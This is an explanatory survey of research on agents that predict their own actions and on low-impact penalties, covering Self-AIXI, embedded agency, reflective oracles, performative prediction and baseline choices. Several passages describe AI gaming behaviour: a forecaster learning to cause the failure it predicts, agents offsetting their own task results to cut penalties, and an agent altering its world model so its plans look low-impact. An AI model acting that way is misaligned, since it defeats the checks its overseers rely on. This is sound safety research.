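The method also takes a lot of computation, because it must work out a choice for every possible situation, including those the agent never reaches. With a million states, ten actions and 20 steps, that is 200 million evaluations even if every action has only one outcome. In an unknown or unpredictable environment, the agent must plan again after each observation. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) points out that this discards the work done for the previous step.

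### Learning a self-model instead

Catt and colleagues propose an agent that learns what it tends to do and skips most of the search. They start from AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, gives each a weight, updates the weights as it observes more, and searches through all possible futures for the best plan. Their alternative, Self-AIXI, keeps the weighted set of environments and adds a weighted set of policies that might describe its own behaviour. The value of an action a is then

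Q(a) = sum over policies π and environments ν of: weight(π) × weight(ν) × Q-value of a in ν if π chooses afterwards

Self-AIXI optimises only its present action and predicts its later ones. It takes the action with the highest value and adds that action to its history, which increases the weight of policies that gave the action a high probability.

A tiny version for the database, with a known environment, could have just two policies in its self-model. Both finish every repair they start, but the careful one always restores the backup, while the careless one does so one time in five. If each has a weight of 0.5, switching the backup off is worth

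0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20) = −2

so the agent leaves the database alone. Then a colleague happens to switch the backup off. The agent sees that having it on is better and switches it on. The careful policy gave that action a probability of 1 and the careless one 0.2, so the weight of the careful policy rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or five sixths. Switching the backup off for a repair is now worth 6, and the agent will do it next time.

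Catt and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the expected gap in value between Self-AIXI and AIXI shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the true environment is among those the agent considers and that the agent's policy is among those in its self-model. The second assumption is strange because the policy depends on the self-model. The proof also assumes that the agent is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that no available action would leave it much further from the best achievable value than the actions it takes. They conjecture but do not prove that this holds, apart from some exotic cases.

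A condition like this is necessary because the self-model learns only from what the agent does. If no colleague had ever switched off the backup, the agent in the example would have kept comparing −2 with 5 and refusing the repair, and would never have learned that it was careful. The theorem also gives no limit on the mistakes the agent may make while learning.

Catt and colleagues need a further assumption about the self-model to get a stronger result, that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally wherever some policy can. They have not yet found interesting cases that satisfy all the conditions at once. They also tested computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in the other two.

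### Expecting a weaker agent to take over

Language models first learn to predict text that people wrote. A developer can turn such a predictor into an agent by asking it which action a successful person would probably take next. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) show in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that this can give the agent a wrong assumption about its own later actions, even if the predictor is perfect.

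In their example, a player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half of the time, whatever the player picks next, and every other sequence loses. The best first move is therefore a diamond. But suppose a model has learned from players who pick at random. These players start with a diamond and win in one game out of eight, and start with a heart and win in one game out of four. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so a model that imitates winners starts with a heart two thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would always pick two more and win, because every winner who started with a diamond did. It usually starts with a heart because the random players, after a first diamond, would probably have picked a heart later and lost.

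Douglas and colleagues call this "predictor-policy incoherence". It makes agents too cautious about plans that need several good moves in a row. Training the model on its own winning games helps, but more data from the same players doesn't. In the card game, each round of this training doubles the odds of a diamond against a heart, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy in any finite problem with a fixed number of steps and a win-or-lose reward at the end, if the starting policy gives every action some chance.

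They also trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and had it imitate winners while playing a random opponent. After two rounds of training on its own games, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theory guarantees a fall only in the limit. These were small models playing simple games, so the size of the effect in a modern language-model agent is unknown.

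A related error makes agents too confident. A model that learns from experts who know a fact it cannot see may treat its own action as evidence that the fact is true. For example, if administrators in the training data switch off a backup only after confirming that a second copy exists, the model may switch one off and then predict that there is a second copy. Douglas and colleagues reproduced this error in a padlock game where the experts knew the code but the model was not given it. Training the model on its own attempts reduced the error to about an eighth of its original level.

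Other researchers have asked language models directly what they would do. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models such as GPT-4o to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether they would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on that behaviour did, but only on simple tasks. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, using text that never described the choices as risky. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking.

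The evidence on forecasts of success is less encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't. Several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, so their mistakes came from the estimates. In the backup example, an agent that believes it restores the backup nine times in ten values the first step at 7 and takes it, but if the true figure is six in ten, the step is worth −2. Newer models have since overtaken those used in all these experiments, and succeeding at a task is not quite the same as keeping to a plan, but the results are a reason to prefer an agent's record to its own forecast.

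### Can an agent give odds on its own choice?

Some philosophers doubt that an agent can sensibly assign probabilities to its own actions while it is deciding. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that such probabilities have no use in a decision, and Isaac Levi summed up the thesis as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) uses a bet to argue against an agent assigning probabilities to its own options while it is choosing between them. Suppose the agent prefers switching the backup off to leaving it on, and somebody offers it a bet that pays 1 point if it switches the backup off. Even at a price of 0.99, the agent can buy the bet, switch the backup off and gain 0.01. It should therefore pay any price up to 1, whatever its past behaviour suggests it will do. If the highest price it will pay measures the probability it assigns to switching the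 backup off, the agent is certain that it will do so. Leaving the backup on is then no longer a serious possibility, so the agent has nothing to decide. Levi accepts that an agent could still attach probabilities to its options, but holds that it could not use them to calculate expected values.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, rejects the link between bets and probabilities. When a bet changes how likely an event is, the bet's price no longer measures the event's probability, but the event can still have one. Hájek, in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), rebuts many of the arguments for Levi's thesis and suggests theoretical uses for such probabilities. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis.

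In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) think that much of the dispute is about words. James Joyce, a prominent opponent of Levi, accepts that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own actions, but also says that it may ignore its evidence about what it is likely to do. Liu and Price see little real difference between this and Levi's view, because Joyce counts as a belief what others would call an intention. They also imagine a person whose digital assistant tracks how likely each of the person's actions is. Together, the person and the assistant have probabilities that the person alone lacks. Similarly, a separate guardrail can forecast the choice that an AI agent is still making.

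Hieronymi argues in *Prediction and Decision* (2026) that a person who is certain what she will do can still decide to do it. She imagines paying neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to take a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she decides to stay on the couch, still confident that she will change her mind, and at 7:30 she does. The walk is certain, but it still depends on her decision, unlike her eventual death, which she can only plan around.

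The dispute matters less for checking side effects than it might seem, because Levi's argument covers only the decision the agent is making now, as White notes and Levi himself stresses. White accepts that a forecast of the present choice is useless as a reason for making it. If someone took "I will probably stay in bed" as a reason to get up, getting up would undermine the forecast. But even on Levi's view, an agent deciding whether to switch off a backup can use the probability that it will later switch it on again. It can also make the later choice part of the present one by writing a single script that switches the backup off, makes the repair and switches the backup on. It then has to predict whether the script will run to the end instead of whether it will remember the last step.

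## Can a prediction include the system that makes it?

An agent that forecasts whether a script will finish may itself affect the outcome. If both run on the same computer, for example, the agent could use up the memory the script needs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call an agent embedded if it is part of the environment it acts on. They contrast such an agent with someone playing a video game, who is outside the game, affects it only through the controller and could in principle hold the whole game in mind. The idealized agent AIXI is like the player. It considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of those environments contains it.

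An embedded agent is part of its environment and smaller than it. To model the environment in every detail, it would have to model itself completely, including the model. A program can contain a full description of its own code, so storage is not the only obstacle. The agent can't use that description to predict what it will do, because if it runs a copy of itself, the copy runs another copy, and none of them reaches an answer.

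A rough self-model is often enough. In the database example, the self-model was just one number, the share of jobs in which the agent restores the backup (80 per cent). An agent can also estimate how much memory it will need and leave some spare.

But with a rough self-model, the true world is no longer among the possibilities the agent considers, which limits what it can learn. Demski and Garrabrant note that one guarantee still holds. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule and gives some model a starting weight of 1/1,024, its forecasts will never be more than 10 bits worse in total than that model's, however long it runs. (A bit is the loss from giving the actual result a probability of one half.) Its beliefs about the world have no such guarantee. Suppose an agent watches a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, a coin that favours heads two to one and a coin that favours tails two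 to one. The agent may switch between these beliefs forever. Similarly, an embedded agent can forecast fairly well and still be wrong about what causes what, which is a problem when checking for side effects.

### Doing the opposite of the forecast

A rough model also fails when the world reacts to the forecast. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and then build the road somewhere else, so adding detail would not make the map any more accurate.

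Suppose a checker has to forecast whether an agent will switch off a backup, and the agent's one rule is to read the forecast and do the opposite. The agent leaves the backup on if the forecast is "off" and switches it off if the forecast is "on". Either forecast is wrong, even if the checker knows the rule and has unlimited computing power. This is a diagonal argument, similar to the proof that no program can detect every harmful program.

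The same thing happens when agents simply try to win. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If the first is going to choose heads, the second can predict this and choose tails, but the first can predict that too and would switch to tails. Whatever the two choices are, the losing player would have switched if it had predicted correctly, so both players can't predict correctly. If each tries to simulate the other, neither ever finishes.

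A checker can avoid the contradiction by keeping its forecast secret, as long as the agent can't work out the forecast, for instance by running its own copy of the checker. Predicting what would happen if a command ran is also easier than predicting whether the agent will choose it, and the checker only needs the first prediction.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can get even this easier question wrong when it reasons about itself as just another part of the world. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. Suppose it knows its own code and has worked out that it will take the $10. To find the expected value of taking the $5, it would have to divide by the probability that it takes the $5, which is zero.

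An agent that uses logical proofs instead can do even worse. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The world simply pays out whichever note the agent takes, so the search ought to fail. But consider this statement, P:

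If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

In classical logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
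4. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows its own code.
5. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a logical system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
6. So P does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Every step of the proof is valid, and P is true. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, but this is true only because it takes the $5. More time to think does not help, since finding the proof takes a long search.

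One repair is for the agent to search for proofs of what the two notes pay, shortest first, and take the better note according to the first proof it finds. In this simple world, it is easy to prove that each note pays its face value, so the agent takes the $10. But if we replace the world with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the proof that each note pays its face value gets longer while the misleading proof barely changes in length, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

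Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure of its own behaviour by having it allow for hardware failure. This often doesn't rule out the misleading proof, and the agent can also draw absurd conclusions from the uncertainty. For example, if it would leave a backup on only after a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, it will associate leaving the backup on with everything else a damaged agent might do, so switching the backup off looks like the safe choice.

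The agent could instead occasionally act at random, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results how good each option is. This is a poor way to learn about irreversible side effects, since the agent would have to delete the live files to find out what deleting them does. A random action can also have different consequences from the same action taken routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a single random theft, but would not hire an agent whose code contains a rule to steal.

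The most practical fix is to take the agent's decision out of the model. Fallenstein and colleagues give their agent a world model with a slot for its action. The agent works out what would happen with each action in the slot, regardless of which one it will choose. If the action in the slot is taking the $10 note, the model predicts that the agent gets $10, and the misleading proof can't be constructed. Ordinary planning methods already do this, as in the calculation for the robot and the vase.

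Demski and Garrabrant reply that separating the agent from the world is most of the difficulty, and that a designer can do it only by looking at the problem from outside. This separation is hard when the world contains something that reasons like the agent. Suppose two instances of the same agent look after two copies of a folder, and each considers deleting its own copy because the other one exists. If each instance predicts the effects of its own action alone, the deletion looks harmless. But because the instances reason alike, both may delete their copies.

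Demski and Garrabrant use the problem of choosing between $5 and $10 to show that we lack a general account of what "if I did something else" means for an agent inside its world. They do not expect real machines to get stuck on this choice. The slot is usually good enough for a check that examines one command on one computer.

### Oracles that toss a coin

Leaving a slot for one agent's action doesn't account for the other agents, who may be making predictions about that agent. Fallenstein and colleagues handle them with an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. Programs ask it questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle is reflective if it answers yes whenever the probability is greater than p and no whenever it is smaller. When the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random,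 with any odds.

A program can query an oracle about whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. If the oracle returns yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is greater than 0.5, the oracle must always answer yes. Then q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is less than 0.5, the oracle must always answer no. Then q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, also a contradiction.
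- If 1 − q is exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer at random, and q = 0.5 fits.

If the program asked about 0.3 instead, the oracle would answer yes 70 per cent of the time and the program would output 1 with probability 0.3.

A graph with the forecast chance of a 1 on the horizontal axis and the resulting chance on the vertical axis helps explain why a consistent answer exists. Wherever the graph meets the diagonal, the forecast is a fixed point, meaning that it remains correct after its own influence is counted. For the contrary program, the graph stays at 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and at 0 for forecasts above it, so it jumps over the diagonal. Random answers at exactly 0.5 allow every resulting chance between 0 and 1 there, which fills the gap with a vertical line that crosses the diagonal at 0.5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends the idea to many quantities at once, and Fallenstein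 and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version to prove that a single oracle can be right about all programs and all thresholds.

Agents that choose their actions by consulting such an oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each agent chooses heads half the time. The oracle removes the contradiction by predicting the probability of each choice rather than the choice itself. A probability of 0.5 that the contrary agent will switch off the backup is a correct forecast, but it doesn't settle whether there will be a backup tonight.

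The existence proof does not show how to build the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a later result that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right probabilities. But nobody can tell how close the current guess is, so the result is of little use to a checker that has to decide now. Small, closed sets of questions are easier. Fallenstein and colleagues turn such a set into a game with finitely many players (three for the contrary program), and any method that finds a Nash equilibrium of the game also gives the oracle's answers.

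Wyeth and colleagues also use reflective oracles to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. The convergence proof for Self-AIXI had to assume this consistency.

### A predictor for worlds that contain it

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) treats the agent and its environment as a single program, a "universe", which produces the agent's actions and observations in one sequence. The predictor is a weighted average over all such programs, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions. Each program can query the predictor a limited number of times per step. This makes the definition circular, because the predictor averages over programs whose behaviour depends on the predictor.

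Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a predictor exists and that its forecasts almost surely converge to the true probabilities in any universe of this class. They also prove that the class includes universes containing agents that plan with the predictor, as long as those agents look a finite number of steps ahead and accept small errors in their calculations. Such agents can therefore learn to predict themselves and each other without an endless chain of predictions about predictions.

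This convergence applies to what actually happens, but a check also needs forecasts for actions that the agent ends up rejecting, and those forecasts can stay wrong. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from any departure from its habits, for example, keeps to them and never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues construct a case in which agents that always look the same number of steps ahead never settle on the best response, even though the true universe is among those they consider. The result covers Self-AIXI and disproves Catt and colleagues' conjecture that the "sensible off-policy" condition holds in all but exotic cases.

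An agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else also treats those actions as evidence. This helps the two instances with the two folders, because each can take its own deletion as a sign that the other will delete too, and so foresee the loss. But it can mislead an agent, as when a model switches off a backup and concludes from having done so that there must be a second copy. Meulemans and colleagues defend this reasoning for embedded agents, arguing that ignoring the evidence makes forecasts less accurate. That seems right if the agent's beliefs about itself are accurate, but those of a model trained on better-informed experts are not.

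No computer can calculate the predictor exactly, since it averages over programs that may never finish. Meulemans and colleagues compare it to a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, trained on data from agents that predict each other. Such a network returns a forecast without simulating anyone, so it cannot get stuck in an endless loop. But it is adjusted gradually on batches of short episodes, while the theory assumes exact Bayesian updating on one unbroken history. Meulemans and colleagues consider it an open problem to train a network that approximates this reliably, so their guarantees do not apply to today's models.

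### Logical induction

Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that knows its own code would then be certain of its next action. But a real agent is unsure what a calculation will give until it finishes it. For example, it might reasonably assign a 10 per cent probability to the millionth decimal digit of pi being a 7, although the digit is fixed. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues presented a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements like this one and improves them over time.

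The program works like a market. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are simple programs that try to profit from mistakes in the prices. Each day, the program sets prices at which the traders it currently considers can gain almost nothing. These prices are again a fixed point, because the traders' orders depend on them, but a computer can find a close enough approximation by searching. In the long run, no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

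The market can also handle statements about itself, such as "today's price of this statement is below 0.5". Traders would profit by buying if the price were clearly below 0.5, because the statement would be true, and by selling if the price were clearly above 0.5, because the statement would be false. Over time, the prices of such statements converge to 0.5, so the market reaches the same answer as the reflective oracle without needing an oracle.

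The method is far too slow for practical use, and its guarantees apply to the long run, with no useful limit on the mistakes it makes before then. It also doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the $5 is called off when the agent takes the $10, so nobody loses money by betting at an absurd price.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect its own accuracy even if nobody is trying to defy it. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in a 2020 paper. Suppose an agent publishes the probability p that a payment service will fail tonight. Customers who see the forecast hurry to pay before the failure, and the extra traffic makes a failure more likely. If the true chance is 0.2 + 0.5p, a forecast of 0.2 leads to a chance of 0.3, and a forecast of 0.9 leads to a chance of 0.65. A consistent forecast has to satisfy

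p = 0.2 + 0.5p

so 0.5p = 0.2 and p = 0.4.

The agent can also find the fixed point, 0.4, by repeatedly correcting its forecast. If it starts at 0.2 and keeps publishing the chance that its last forecast produced, it publishes 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on. The distance from 0.4 halves each time because the chance moves only half as far as the forecast. If the chance moved further than the forecast, the corrections would lead away from the fixed point.

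An accurate forecast can make a failure more likely. If customers treat silence like a forecast of zero, the chance of a failure is 0.2 without a forecast and 0.4 with the only accurate one.

Other reactions can produce several consistent forecasts or none.

| Reaction to the forecast | Chance of failure | Consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic grows steadily with p | 0.2 + 0.5p | 0.4 |
| Customers rush if p is 0.5 or more | 0.1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.95 | 0.1 and 0.95 |
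| Engineers add servers if p is 0.5 or more | 0.8 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0.1 | None |

In the second row, either forecast would be accurate, so the forecaster in effect decides whether the service is likely to fail. Training could push it towards the forecast that makes failure likely. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens (1 for a failure, 0 for none). By this measure, the average error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the low forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the high one, so a system rewarded for small errors on its own published forecasts would learn to cause the failure. In the third row, the chance of failure jumps as p changes, and no forecast matches the chance of failure it produces. If the chance of failure changed continuously with p, at least one forecast would be consistent.

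### Publishing as an intervention

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design called Scientist AI. A predictor learns to approximate the posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and a fixed set of data. Separate code, called the scaffold, decides which forecasts to release.

The predictor treats publishing a forecast as an intervention, an action that sets a value from outside. This differs from learning that someone has published the forecast. If a forecaster usually publishes 0.9 only after it has seen disk errors, then seeing it publish 0.9 is evidence of disk errors, but setting the forecast to 0.9 is no evidence about the disks and can only affect what happens afterwards. The predictor can therefore estimate the chance of failure separately for each possible forecast. With the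 steadily growing traffic, that chance is 0.3 if the scaffold publishes 0.2, and 0.65 if it publishes 0.9. These estimates don't have to match the published number, so the posterior needs no fixed point.

The fixed point matters only when the scaffold chooses what to release. The scaffold looks for a number that the predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it. If several numbers qualify, the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm, which would favour 0.1 over 0.95. The predictor's training must not reward it for the effects of its published forecasts, so it should have no incentive to bring about the failure.

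Bengio and colleagues use a counter that moves up or down by one at each step to show how much could depend on this. The chance of moving up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between one quarter and three quarters. Every forecast in this range is correct, so a forecaster could steer the counter without being wrong. Their formal condition requires the predictor to treat futures alike if its starting assumptions don't distinguish between them. In this example, the condition rules out steering the counter towards a target on one side of zero, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out steering towards zero itself.

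When no consistent forecast exists, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest, but this can be a bad choice. In the engineers' case, with forecasts rounded to two decimals, publishing 0.49 leads to a 0.8 chance of failure, a gap of 0.31. Publishing 0.50 leads to a 0.1 chance, a gap of 0.40. The scaffold would publish 0.49, the engineers would do nothing, and the service would probably fail. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to use predicted harm as a criterion, or to withhold a forecast that would raise the risk too much. In this case, though, it would be better to tell the engineers that the chance of failure is 0.8 without extra servers and 0.1 with them, because both forecasts stay correct whatever they decide.

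Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for such a predictor but do not present a finished system. Treating a forecast as an intervention also holds only that one forecast fixed. The system still makes later forecasts by its usual rule, and the effect of today's forecast may depend on what the system publishes tomorrow. A predictor with limited computing power therefore still needs a rough model of itself.

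## Can "change as little as possible" be made precise?

A checker with only a rough model of the world may still be able to estimate how much an action would change the world, and penalise larger changes more heavily. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposes such a penalty for very powerful AI systems, which could do enormous damage while pursuing an ordinary goal. For example, a system whose only goal was to keep spam out of somebody's inbox could succeed by shutting down the internet.

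### A task score minus a penalty

The agent in this proposal maximises

U = u − μR

where u is its score for the task, R is the penalty for impact, and μ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The task score has an upper limit, which the agent can come close to without much difficulty. The penalty has no limit.

The limit on u keeps the agent from accepting a huge penalty in exchange for an even bigger score. In an example from Armstrong's 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the agent's score rises with every paperclip it makes, up to a thousand. Suppose each paperclip is worth 1 point and μ is 10. Making 1,000 paperclips from the wire in the factory has an impact of 20, so the total after the penalty is 1,000 − (10 × 20) = 800. Taking over every steelworks in the country and making a billion paperclips has an impact of 100,000, so the total is 1,000 − (10 × 100,000) = −999,000.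 Doing nothing totals 0, so the agent makes its thousand paperclips and stops. Without the limit, the steelworks plan would total 999 million.

In Arbital's *Low impact*, Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why telling an agent to change as little as possible might be easier than telling it what to avoid. Which changes are bad depends on complicated human values, while the size of a change might have a simple definition. A list of forbidden changes also leaves gaps when the agent gains new abilities. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that people probably disagree less about the size of a change than about its value, since even Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a big change.

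The approach assumes that big changes tend to be bad, which is somewhat plausible because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. But a small change can do more harm than a large one. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Other things being equal, it would release one tonne of poison rather than five tonnes of oxygen. Changing the penalty weight μ doesn't help, because a high value shuts the plant down and the system still prefers to release the poison at a lower one.

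### Counting changes and measuring distances

Counting the things an action affects, the most obvious measure of impact, can't separate minor actions from major ones because every action affects everything at least slightly. Yudkowsky points out that even twitching a thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms on the other side of the galaxy. If a world model has a million variables and every action affects all of them, R is a million for both making tea and starting a war. Subtracting the same number from every option's score leaves their order unchanged, so the agent behaves as if there were no penalty.

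The designers might not notice this in testing. A simple world model has few connections between the agent's actions and the rest of the world, so the count would work at first. It would stop working once the agent had learned enough physics, and by then the agent might be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

Another measure is the total distance between where each atom ends up and where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. The twitching thumb adds almost nothing at first, but in a chaotic system the difference grows. Since any action eventually rearranges the atmosphere, a hurricane the agent causes on purpose may add little or nothing to the total. Physical distance also has little to do with what people care about. Naiff and Goel cite Armstrong's example of an agent that slightly unbalances the Earth, shifting the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone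 on Earth would be a trivial change by comparison, because it would displace so much less mass.

*Worrying about the Vase*, by Alex Turner (TurnTrout), proposed penalizing every change to an object except those on a list of permitted changes. In a test on 100 randomly generated grid worlds with moderate sensor noise, an agent with this penalty caused no side effects, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. But the method misses damage that leaves an object looking the same. Turner's example is passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive.

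### Comparing forecasts

Armstrong and Levinstein propose to fix this by comparing forecasts instead of outcomes. They would describe the world with millions or even billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent would forecast all of them twice, once assuming it is running and once assuming it never started, and R would measure the difference between the two forecasts. The designers could send the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the second forecast makes sense.

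Suppose a region has a 10 per cent chance of a storm next month whether or not the agent runs. The two forecasts are the same, so the penalty is zero. The actual weather may still depend on the agent, because even the heat from its computer disturbs the air. If the outcomes with and without the agent are effectively independent, the chance of a storm with the agent but not without it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent. The reverse is equally likely, so the outcomes differ 18 per cent of the time. Armstrong's 2012 post avoids penalizing the agent for this by specifying that it must estimate each probability before subtracting. If the agent found a way to make the storm certain, the forecasts would be 100 and 10 per cent, and it would be penalized for the 90-point difference.

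The same reasoning applies to accidents of history. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI system that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast decided the election, but nobody could have predicted which candidate it would help, so serving it should count as low impact.

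In the discussion of the 2012 post, Paul Christiano explains mathematically why such forecasts barely change. If a hurricane forms when an odd number of small events happen, changing any one event always changes the outcome. But if the agent is only 90 per cent sure about each of 50 other events, changing that one event shifts its forecast by just 0.8^50, or about one in 70,000.

The choice of formula for R matters too. One that Armstrong and Levinstein suggest is

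R = max over w of |P(V_w | on) − P(V_w | off)|

where V_w is the full list of values that the variables have in world w. Taken literally, this formula can miss a disaster. Thirty independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to be yes or no, have over a billion combinations. If the agent makes one disaster certain and leaves the other variables alone, it at most doubles the probability of any combination, so R is less than one billionth. Comparing the forecasts for each variable separately would give 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that softer versions of the formula could work as well.

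Another proposal is to measure an agent's impact by how hard its effects are to detect. If we can't tell today whether a certain person lived in 19th-century London, that person probably had little impact. Similarly, an agent could estimate how much data from 50 years in the future an ideal observer would need to work out that the agent had run. The more data the observer needs, the lower the impact.

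### Victims nobody can name

A penalty that ignores unpredictable effects could be too lenient. Yudkowsky asks whether it would let an agent release a poison as long as the agent doesn't know who will get hurt.

Suppose a chemical would kill 100 people in a city of a million, where about 8,000 people die in an ordinary year. Each resident's forecast chance of dying that year would rise only from 0.80 to 0.81 per cent, but the forecast number of deaths in the city would rise from 8,000 to 8,100. The agent can forecast this total without predicting who would die, so a penalty that includes changes in the total would count all 100 deaths.

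This reply works only if the designers include the right totals and choose a suitable measure. If the chemical would kill one person, the expected yearly total would rise by one. But chance alone typically moves that total by about 90, so a measure based on detecting the agent's influence on it would give almost no penalty.

No choice of totals helps if the agent wrongly believes the chemical is harmless, because it then forecasts 8,000 deaths either way. Naiff and Goel also warn that an agent has an incentive to change its own world model so that its plans appear low-impact.

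### Compared with what?

Any measure of change needs a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small grid worlds. It also proposed using rollouts, which simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing more.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent blocks changes it did not cause |
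| Never having acted | The agent undoes the benefits of its task |
| Doing nothing from now on, next state only | The agent pays nothing for delayed harm |
| Doing nothing from now on, with rollouts | The agent has no reason to prevent a harm it has already paid for |

The starting state works well as a baseline if nothing changes unless the agent changes it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a dish of sushi moves on a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, while the agent only has to reach a certain square. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Agents that used this baseline with either of two penalties based on future options took the dish off the belt and scored 0, where 1 was the best possible score. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

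If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too, and the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent may undo its own work. In another test, a vase is about to fall off a belt and break, and the agent earns 50 points for rescuing it. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step in which the world differs from the baseline, and 18 steps remain after the rescue. If the agent leaves the vase safe, it finishes with 50 − 18 = 32 points. If it puts the vase back on the belt and the vase breaks within four steps, it finishes with 46. Researchers call this offsetting. In Yudkowsky's version, an agent cures cancer and then keeps the world's death rate where it was. Agents in the vase test offset their rescues under several penalties, but not under those that counted only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt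 is reversible.

Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes the incentive to offset. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so breaking it would bring a new penalty. But an agent that compares only the next state misses delayed harm. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika Krakovna, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. The vase is still intact just after the drop, and from then on it will break even if the agent does nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for the damage.

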